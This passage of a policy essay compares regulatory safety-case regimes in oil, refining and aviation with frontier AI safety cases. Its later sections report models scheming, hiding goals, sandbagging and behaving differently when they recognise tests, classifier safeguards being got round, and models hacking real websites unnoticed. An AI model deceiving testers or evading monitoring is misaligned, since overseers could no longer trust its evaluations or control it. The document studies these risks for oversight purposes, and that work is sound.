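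Supporters can reply that governments can hire more people, as Britain did when it greatly expanded its offshore inspectorate while introducing safety cases. But Congress would have to provide the money before the regime started and keep providing it in years without accidents. Trust takes longer to build. Norway's regulator relies on continual discussion with companies and unions, although it also makes surprise inspections and can refuse consent. American companies and regulators are more used to settling disagreements in court, and an operator may be less frank in a document that a lawyer could later use against it.

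Steinzor also criticised the secrecy of safety cases. Britain does not routinely publish them, so people outside the company and the regulator cannot check whether an accepted case was any good. Supporters argue that publication could help saboteurs and make companies less candid. Both concerns are reasonable, but they justify redacting sensitive details more than withholding the whole document. Offshore workers often knew little about the system either. In HSE's 1995 survey, nearly a quarter of them thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, though 72% said requiring one made them more confident that companies were managing risks.

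### California's refineries

The United States soon had a chance to try safety cases onshore. On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapour surrounded 19 workers, who all escaped before or shortly after it ignited. About 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment, mostly for breathing problems and other effects of the smoke.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that Chevron's own specialists had recommended inspecting pipes of this kind more thoroughly. Managers had not acted on the advice. Existing regulations required refineries to analyse their hazards, but not to reduce the risk to any particular level or to convince a regulator that they had done so. State inspectors had spent only about 150 hours on planned inspections of the refinery in the six years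 before the fire.

In a December 2013 draft, CSB staff proposed that California adopt a safety case regime for refineries. The following month, two of the board's three members declined to approve the draft and asked for more study. They wanted better evidence that safety cases reduced accidents and that the approach would work in the United States. Both requests were reasonable, and the North Sea statistics did not provide either kind of evidence.

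California chose to strengthen its existing rules instead. Since October 2017, refineries have had to review how each process could corrode or otherwise damage equipment, which directly addresses the cause of the Richmond fire. They must also assess their safety culture, let workers stop dangerous operations, and consider removing a hazard before relying on alarms or procedures to control it. The state charged refineries a fee to pay for more inspectors. The rules require much of what goes into a safety case, but unlike under a safety case regime, a refinery can operate without the state first accepting its analysis.

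Major fires at refineries in Martinez and El Segundo in 2025 showed that California's new rules had not eliminated serious accidents. They do not show that a safety case regime would have done better, because California has too few refineries for a comparison and the North Sea has had its own problems with poor maintenance. California's experience does show how hard it is to transfer a regime whose benefits nobody can measure. Regulators could identify the analysis that Chevron had failed to do and require it, which was easier to defend than rebuilding the whole system.

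### When safety cases seem to work

The condition most likely to be essential is a competent regulator that can reject the safety case and inspect what it describes. HSE could refuse to let a platform operate, and its questions about safety cases led to some engineering changes. The Nimrod project team, by contrast, was judging work it had commissioned for an aircraft it needed to keep flying. But acceptance alone is not enough. Platforms with accepted cases still had corroded equipment in 2007, and the clearest fall in releases came after HSE began paying more attention to the platforms' physical condition.

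The people who operate the system also need to take part in the analysis, because they know which alarms fail and which procedures crews ignore. They need to be able to report bad news without losing their jobs. Operators have to update the safety case when they modify the system or learn from a failure, as the Nimrod team should have done after the duct burst.

Safety cases probably work better alongside fixed rules than in place of them. Where engineers already agree on a precaution, such as checking for a known type of corrosion, letting each company argue about whether it is necessary achieves little. Safety cases are more useful for hazards that arise from a particular combination of equipment and people. Even then, analysts can recognise a dangerous combination only if they know enough about how the system can fail, and they need enough time to change the design if they find one.

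## Does separation change what regulators do?

A regulator that can reject a company's safety argument may still choose not to. Advocates of separation expect regulators to be stricter once they no longer have to promote the industry, and they cite the Atomic Energy Commission, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and Japan's old nuclear regulator. But people chose those examples because the regulators had failed. A fairer test would include agencies without famous disasters and follow regulators after governments had separated them from promoters.

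### Scoring 144 agencies

Carrigan, in *Structured to Fail?*, a book published in 2017, compared agencies across the US government. The data came from the White House budget office, which rated nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, the dissertation behind the book, matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies. Each agency's score was the average of its programmes' ratings for achieving their goals, with larger programmes counting for more. Agencies that combined regulation with other work did worst:

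| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Does both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The combined agencies scored nine points lower than the rest. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about the same size when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department.

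The scores have several weaknesses. The White House rated its own programmes, and under George W. Bush, agencies with a conservative reputation scored markedly higher. Only 11 agencies had regulation as their only mission. A review by the Cato Institute acknowledged that a regulator might score well by efficiently destroying an industry, because the ratings did not measure whether its rules were good. An agency could also meet its inspection targets and still miss a coming disaster. Governments may also give several missions to agencies whose work is already harder.

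The combined agencies were no worse at regulation than at their other work, averaging 49 for their regulatory programmes and 48 for the others. This weakens the case for separation, because the regulatory average should have been lower if promotion had crowded out safety.

Carrigan thinks agencies with conflicting missions struggle partly because their staff are less sure what they are supposed to achieve, and partly because their divisions cooperate badly. Putting the missions in separate divisions can make an agency's goals clearer, but the divisions then share less information. Splitting the agency in two can cause the same problem. Carrigan therefore argues that keeping conflicting missions together can be better when the work behind them overlaps. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) also found that agencies with more programmes performed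 worse, so some of the poor performance may come from having too much to do.

### Goals that are hard to measure

There are theoretical reasons to expect safety to suffer in a combined agency. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applied economists' work on employers and employees to government. He argued that an agency will tend to neglect a goal that is hard to measure if pursuing it interferes with one that is easy to measure. This can happen even if officials are honest and want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress can reward only the results it sees. Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which critics accused of favouring timber production over conservation. Timber is easy to count, but conservation is hard to measure, partly because many endangered animals are hard to find.

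Biber's theory seems to predict that combined agencies would be worst at regulation, whereas Carrigan found that they were equally weak at everything. Both could be right, because the White House scored agencies on written goals, and its ratings may have left out the parts of safety that are hardest to measure.

Biber doubts that splitting agencies will often help. If separate agencies managed logging, grazing and recreation in the same forest, they would constantly have to coordinate, and any body that settled their disputes would face the same conflict between uses that a single agency would. Leasing and safety officials face the same problem in an offshore oilfield.

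Biber's alternatives leave the agency whole. A second agency could comment on its decisions or have the power to block them. For example, federal wildlife officials review other agencies' projects to ensure that the projects do not drive an endangered species to extinction. The power to block has more effect than comments but leads to more lawsuits. Congress can also change who works at an agency. A law that took effect in 1970 required agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects, and several hired biologists and other specialists to do it. Biber thinks these specialists can gradually change an agency's priorities from the inside.

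### How much MMS's structure explains

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, many people blamed MMS's weak regulation on its job of collecting royalties. Carrigan found little evidence for this. The revenue staff were mostly in Colorado, while the platform inspectors worked near the Gulf of Mexico. The two groups used different computer systems, and the offshore staff passed on production figures so poorly that it was harder to audit the companies' payments.

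The two divisions also competed for money. The offshore division's budget fell by 38% in the fifteen years to 1997, and its regulatory programme lost 24%, while the revenue division's staff grew by 48%. Congress let MMS spend some of the rent from oil leases on its own work, and critics objected. Approving more drilling would not have raised this rent, because it came only from leases that were not yet producing, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. The money also helped reverse the cuts to regulation.

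Some MMS staff were too close to the industry. Employees at the office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from offshore companies. One of them told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and that they "grew up in the same towns". Moving the royalty collectors or leasing staff to another agency would not have changed these ties.

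Carrigan argues convincingly that collecting royalties conflicted little with safety regulation, but the argument is weaker for leasing. Carrigan acknowledges that because one division handled both leasing and safety, MMS could favour development when politicians and the public wanted more oil. Carrigan also points out that before 2010 Congress complained much more about MMS's revenue collection than about its safety work, but this is weak evidence, because a regulator can be lax for years before a disaster exposes it. The research therefore gives only limited support to the 2026 merger, in which Interior reunited leasing with safety but kept royalties separate.

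### The offshore safety bureau after 2011

When the Interior Department split the leasing and safety bureaus in 2011, it tried hard to keep their daily work the same. Both had their Gulf headquarters in the same New Orleans office and used the same computer system. Planners identified at least 49 points at which the bureaus depended on each other, and arranged for information to keep moving between them. Carrigan notes that a senior official told Congress's Government Accountability Office that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a problem.

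The clearest improvement was in resources. In September 2010, the Obama administration asked Congress for an extra $91 million for offshore oversight in 2011, including $25 million from higher inspection fees. The number of inspectors rose from about 55 at the time of the spill to about 90 two years later. Some of the money was meant for the reorganisation, but the disaster had made politicians willing to spend, and Congress could have paid for the same inspectors without the reorganisation.

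Enforcement improved much less. In 2016, GAO reported that the safety bureau, BSEE, was still using procedures from before the spill to investigate accidents and choose penalties. A year later, GAO found that a plan to inspect the riskiest facilities first had stalled, partly because headquarters had made too little use of what its regional staff knew. BSEE introduced a version of the plan in 2018, seven years after the bureau opened.

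GAO's later reports describe similar problems. In 2021, it found that BSEE did not inspect active pipelines under water and relied on monthly surface checks and on pressure sensors that could miss leaks. In 2022, it criticised BSEE for doing almost nothing about cyberattacks on offshore platforms, although the bureau had recognised the danger in 2015. In 2024, it reported that companies had missed the deadline for removing or sealing more than three quarters of their old wells and platforms in the Gulf, and that BSEE rarely forced them to act.

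GAO looks for shortcomings, so its reports are not a balanced account of BSEE's work. They also can't show how MMS would have performed if Interior had kept it intact and given it the same money. But BSEE tolerated missed deadlines for years even though it had no leases to sell.

### Norway's split

American officials cited Norway as a model when they divided MMS. On 1 January 2004, Norway moved responsibility for safety from its Petroleum Directorate, which manages oil and gas resources, to a new Petroleum Safety Authority. As in New Orleans, this changed the formal structure more than people's working lives. The directorate had already answered to different ministries for resources and safety, and the new authority stayed in the same building in Stavanger.

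Serious gas leaks on Norwegian installations fell from about 40 in 2002 to about 10 in 2007. The decline began before the split, however, and the oil companies had set themselves a target in 2003 for reducing leaks. In November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath the Snorre A platform and surrounded the platform, but did not ignite. The new authority had been open for less than a year and had had little time to prevent the leak, which it called one of the most serious incidents in the history of Norwegian oil.

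In January 2019, fifteen years after the split, Norway's auditor general provided a better test of the authority's conduct. The auditors found that the authority often accepted, without checking, companies' assurances that they had corrected serious problems, and that it was slow to use its stronger powers when companies failed to act. One example was Goliat, a new platform in the Barents Sea, which the authority had allowed to start production in 2016 despite known problems, including electrical equipment that might ignite leaking gas.

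The authority had the legal power to impose fines and stop production, and it did not share a director with the people promoting oil production. Its reluctance to use these powers came at least partly from Norway's preference for discussion over punishment. Companies may report problems more openly under that approach, but the regulator still has to check whether they have done what they promised.

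### Aviation after 1996

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how a company can gain influence over a regulator that has stopped promoting its industry. A 1958 law required the FAA to encourage air travel as well as make it safe. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had wrongly packed and labelled old oxygen generators, which started a fire in the hold. The FAA had earlier refused to require smoke detectors in that type of hold because it thought the cost exceeded the benefit.

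Critics blamed the dual mandate, and in October 1996 Congress removed the duty to promote aviation and made safety the FAA's highest priority. The legislators who agreed the final text wrote that they did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or its work. They mainly wanted to remove the public impression of a conflict. Congress also left some of the old language in place. Biber quotes the 2000 edition of the federal code, which still required the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

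From February 2009 to January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But accident rates had been falling for decades before 1996 because of better engines, warning systems and training, so the new mandate can't explain much of this record.

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, companies such as Boeing could select and manage these employees. About 45 people at the FAA eventually oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work. When the FAA began certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met its rules. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of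 91.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could set it off.

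In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided what training pilots needed did not. Also in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training staff to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

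In 2012, Boeing had also tested in a simulator how quickly a pilot would react if MCAS activated by mistake. One test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test. Some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test and did not report it either.

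Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could train for the MAX on a computer, without expensive simulator sessions. It had also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

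The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

Between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA made this decision after learning what MCAS could do, so missing information explains only part of its failure.

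### The House inquiry and the 2020 reform

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, followed an 18-month investigation. It blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if an aircraft could comply and still crash twice in five months, the rules needed to be fixed. Levin and Beene reported in *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max* that the committee had also accused Boeing, in earlier findings, of "efforts to obfuscate information" about how the plane worked.

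The FAA had become dependent on Boeing even though the law no longer required it to promote the industry. Boeing's employees had the knowledge, Boeing managed their careers, and the FAA had too few engineers to notice what they left out. Congress encouraged this dependence in early October 2018, less than a month before the Lion Air crash, by passing a law that required the FAA to make fuller use of delegation. Delegation long predates the 1996 reform, which did nothing to limit it. Companies can use delegation to regain the influence they lose when a government separates regulation from promotion. Private assessors hired by AI developers could create a similar dependence.

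Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine companies that interfere with these employees' work. It must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions that rely on those assumptions. The law kept delegation because the FAA could not have replaced more than a thousand specialists quickly, if at all.

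The reform did not solve every problem at Boeing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. The head of the FAA told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited how many MAXs the company could build each month. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety approvals for individual aircraft. The FAA had issued these itself for the MAX since the crashes.

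### What structure leaves out

The main benefit of separation is probably that safety gets more attention inside government, as Walter Cruickshank saw at Interior. A separate regulator also has a budget that outsiders can follow and a head they can hold responsible. These advantages might have helped at the Atomic Energy Commission. But a regulator also needs enough skilled staff, and GAO reported in 2014 that Interior was struggling to hire and keep engineers and inspectors because oil companies paid much more.

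Legal powers matter too, and the offshore split did not change them. The maximum fine for an offshore safety violation is about $55,000 a day, while the Deepwater Horizon cost BP about $1 million a day to run. If obeying a rule would have delayed the rig by one day, BP would have saved money by breaking it, even if it paid the maximum fine for 18 days. BSEE can also shut down a platform, which costs a company far more than a fine, but an official who orders a shutdown needs to know that superiors will support it.

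Political support tends to disappear quickly. According to Carrigan, in the fourteen years before the spill, only one congressional hearing at which MMS testified dealt seriously with regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land. There were 13 such hearings in 2010, seven in 2011 and three in 2012. Public opinion reverted even faster. In March 2010, a month before the spill, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who did the opposite by 15 percentage points. Opinion swung towards the environment while the oil was flowing, but by March 2011, seven months before the safety bureau opened, growth led by 18 points.

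## Can anyone write a convincing safety case for a frontier model?

Skilled staff and political support would help an AI regulator judge safety cases only if developers could write cases worth judging. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) thought it was not yet feasible to write a complete case covering every serious risk throughout a model's life. They instead worked out one part in detail, an argument that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. Less than two years later, that argument no longer worked for the most capable models.

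### How the argument fits together

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "offering this model to the public does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks". Nobody can prove such a broad claim directly, so the writer divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. One of the narrowest might be that the model solved fewer hacking exercises than a trainee would, supported by the scores and the records of the test runs.

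Each step down depends on assumptions, which the writer has to state. A developer that divides the risk into five kinds of attack assumes there are no others. If it tests the model on exercises, it assumes that a model that fails them would also fail in a real attack. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

Engineers usually draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, or "goals", and parallelograms explain the strategy for dividing one goal into several. Circles refer to evidence, ovals state assumptions, and rounded boxes give context, such as which version of the model the case covers. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in GSN, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A diagram makes a missing step easier to spot, but it doesn't show whether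 the evidence is good.

Developers can support the top claim in several ways. In an inability argument, they claim that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. In a safeguards argument, they accept that it could, but claim that their filters, account checks and monitoring stop people from misusing it. In a trustworthiness argument, they claim that the model would behave well even if it had the ability and opportunity to cause harm. In other arguments, they accept that the model might have bad aims, and rely on people or other software to watch it and limit what it can do.

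Inability is the simplest of these arguments and covers the most situations. It still holds if someone steals the model's weights, whereas a thief can remove most safeguards. Buhl and colleagues also relied on inability in their early sketch of a safety case. They listed dangerous capabilities as "red lines" and offered evidence that the model crossed none of them, but they did not claim that such a case would be enough even for the next few models.

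### The cyberattack template

Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no cybersecurity expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The sub-claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers need to examine at least the easiest harmful tasks, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones.

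The developer cannot test this on a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the developer also has to estimate how well people at each level do with only an internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises, apprentices 35%, and non-experts using the model 20%. The sub-claim would hold, because the model improves the non-experts' score but leaves it well below the apprentices'.

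The developer can also test the model working alone, with or without hints from an evaluator. This matters because a skilled attacker could build an automated agent around the model that achieves more than a person typing questions into it. The testers have to get the best performance they can from the model by rewriting their instructions, giving it tools such as a web browser, and training it further on similar tasks. They should stop only when more effort brings little improvement.

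Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the template relies on what the company does about them after release. The company has to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if the case no longer holds. This part of the argument fails if the company has published the model's weights.

Goemans and colleagues identify many other ways the case could fail. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose exercises the model does badly on. Attackers may have private collections of software flaws to train the model with, and governments keep some methods of attack secret. Even after finding a serious problem, the company may be reluctant to switch off a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues suggest ways to address some of these doubts, such as setting the pass mark cautiously or having outsiders approve the choice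 of exercises.

A more basic problem is that the template measures whether a model makes attackers more skilled but ignores how many attacks it lets them carry out. A model that makes nobody more skilled could still let one criminal attack a thousand targets instead of ten, so every sub-claim about skill could be true while the top claim was false. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later research.

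### Why inability arguments have weakened

In 2024, developers mostly relied on their models' inability to cause serious harm, often without setting out the argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company restricted in April because of its hacking ability, reported a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, the model "saturates" many of the specific tests used to assess danger, scoring so high that the tests can no longer measure how much more it could do. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but had to rely more on its own judgement.

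By June, Anthropic was relying on safeguards against cyberattacks. Classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests, send any cyber work they detect on Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. As a result, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, although Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, scored far higher on skills such as writing code to exploit software flaws.

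The inability argument has weakened for biological and chemical weapons too. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. The argument remains more plausible for tasks that models still do worse than people. In September, for example, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was well below the company's own researchers and engineers at AI research.

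A safeguards argument needs different evidence. The company has to show that its classifiers catch dangerous requests, that outsiders paid to get round them rarely succeed, and that it quickly blocks the methods that work. It also has to vet the customers it exempts from the classifiers and protect the model's weights from theft. Much of this evidence concerns the company's staff and procedures, which can change even if the model does not.

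Such evidence can also go out of date quickly. Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, so a regulator that had accepted a safety case on the day of release would already have needed a revised one. The original case would not necessarily have been worthless, because a good case would have included how quickly the company could respond and whether other defences would hold in the meantime.

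### Calculating confidence

Suppose that a cyber safety case depends on four sub-claims, all of which must be true. A reviewer is 95% confident that the developer has identified the relevant attacks and 95% confident that it ran the tests correctly. The reviewer is only 90% confident that the exercises resemble real attacks, and 90% that the testers got the best out of the model. If errors in the four sub-claims are independent, confidence in the whole is:

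0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

There is therefore a 27% chance that at least one sub-claim is wrong. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is faulty, so this is not the chance of disaster. But few people would board an aircraft if an inspector were only 73% confident in the argument that it was safe.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same rushed team may have chosen the attacks, designed the exercises and run the tests. If errors tend to occur together, the chance that all four sub-claims are true rises, to at most 90%, the reviewer's confidence in the weakest sub-claim. If no two errors can occur together, the chance falls to 70%, which is 100% minus the reviewer's doubts about the four sub-claims (5, 5, 10 and 10 points).

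Linked errors do much more damage when one safeguard is supposed to back up another. Suppose a company has two filters, each with a 90% chance of stopping an attack. An attacker has a 1% chance of getting past both if they fail independently, but a 10% chance if every attack that gets past one also gets past the other.

A reviewer may also have overlooked a cause that would undermine every sub-claim. If all four figures depend on the model not deliberately underperforming, and the reviewer is only 90% sure of that, overall confidence falls from 73% to about 66%.

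Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this kind of calculation to the part of the cyber template that deals with novel attacks. They assumed 60% confidence that the company would detect an attack within a day, 90% that it would revise the safety case within five days, and 80% that it would take the model offline within one more. They also added figures for the assumptions behind these claims. Multiplying all the figures gave about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. This sum is exact only if no two of the doubts can be true at once, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as exact if the doubts are independent.

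Reaching 95% confidence in this fragment alone would have required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. A complete safety case would have many more components, and 95% might still be too low for a catastrophic risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, but only if no single mistake would undermine them all.

They also tried to make the percentages less subjective. They asked 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to estimate the chance that each of the template's eight doubts was justified, and repeated the process until the answers roughly agreed. The estimates for seven of the doubts were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a scheming model would get past attempts to reveal its abilities through further training, was 19%. Barrett and colleagues expected more work on the safety case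 to reduce most of the doubts. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model share the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The calculation is probably more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for producing a number that a regulator could rely on.

### What AI researchers left out

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" but missed much of the engineering behind it. They mainly criticize the AI versions for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI safety case should likewise explain what data the developer used, how it trained the model, and which hazards it tried to remove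 during development.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks with monitoring records and emergency plans, without an argument to connect them. This is a real gap, because a plan to respond to attacks does not show that there is no risk of one. They object to the proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a separate "pretraining safety case", since decisions at one stage of training affect the hazards at the next. They also dispute a suggestion they find in the same work, that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable models. The more dangerous a model is, the more its safety may depend on whether staff can stop a release.

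They then sketch their own safety case in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it covers two hazards. One is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals but secretly pursues others. The argument for each hazard is that the developer has suitable controls during development, at release and afterwards.

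Feakins and colleagues use the example of weapons to show how the underlying risk assessment would work. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant. The developer could therefore use people's judgements of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Because this method is imperfect, the developer could also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone at the company would then have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk or pay for further precautions. Each decision would leave a record that a reviewer could question.

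For deceptive alignment, Feakins and colleagues point to work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. That work used the same kind of training about safety rules to reduce the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But a model that recognised the tests might behave well only during them. The sketch also combines evidence from research on different models, so it could not support a claim about any particular one. Feakins and colleagues present it only to illustrate the method.

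The comparison with aviation also has limits. AI developers cannot yet predict a model's abilities or goals from the way they trained it, so a safety case for a model has to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an aircraft relies on test flights. A record of earlier decisions would still help reviewers see where a hazard might have come from and give the company a reason to deal with it before training ended.

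### Company reports as safety cases

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. One advantage is that a company can conclude in a risk report that the risk is high, whereas a safety case is supposed to show that the system is safe enough. Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed any developer has published, and they contain much of what a safety case would.

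Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, set out a similar argument as numbered claims. Past experience gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, tests had found none, and the model was not good enough at deception to have fooled the tests. The same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the approach to four threats:

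| Threat | What the argument mainly relies on | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model sabotages research or decisions | No sign of dangerous goals; limited ability to deceive; monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Inability | Very low |
| Someone makes a known chemical or biological weapon | Safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
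| Someone makes a novel chemical or biological weapon | Inability | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed two parts of this work. In March, METR (2026) agreed with the rating for sabotage but found several sub-claims weak without more analysis. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR was confident in its conclusion partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

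METR was more critical of the section on automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

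An offshore regulator that received a case like this could have sent it back and withheld permission until the company improved it. That would have delayed a model whose risk, according to METR, was very low. But a regulator has to decide before release, when evidence from weeks of public use does not yet exist, and such evidence cannot justify the release afterwards. METR's reviews show that outsiders can find serious flaws in such reports, but METR had no power to stop Anthropic from offering the model.

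Anthropic also sets its own standard for acceptable risk. In its February report, it argued that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and staying in business lets it do other beneficial things. This test, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is less strict than ALARP. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary, puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall assessments. Overall assessments may describe the danger better, but outsiders will find it harder to show that the company has failed one.

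In August, the company nevertheless raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In some of these, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

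In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, welcomed the August report's openness but doubted many of its arguments. Anthropic relied partly on monitoring to catch misbehaviour, although it had not noticed its own models hacking real websites until it reviewed old records. A regulator could also have insisted on a separate threat model for cyberattacks, which the report lacked even though Anthropic's newest models had improved most in that area.

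Mowshowitz points out that the August argument depends heavily on its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as planning without revealing it in their written reasoning. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A reviewer who multiplied separate confidence figures for each claim would miss this dependence.

### Hidden goals and models that recognise tests

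Anthropic's case on hidden goals is partly an inability argument, because it relies on the model being unable to deceive its testers. It will therefore weaken as models become more capable, as the cyber argument did. METR's main disagreement with the February sabotage report was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring.

Many models can recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families, and warns that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify what kind of awareness was measured. It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in the experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased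 its covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. It also cites evidence that a model's knowledge of tests can make it behave more safely even if it never mentions being tested.

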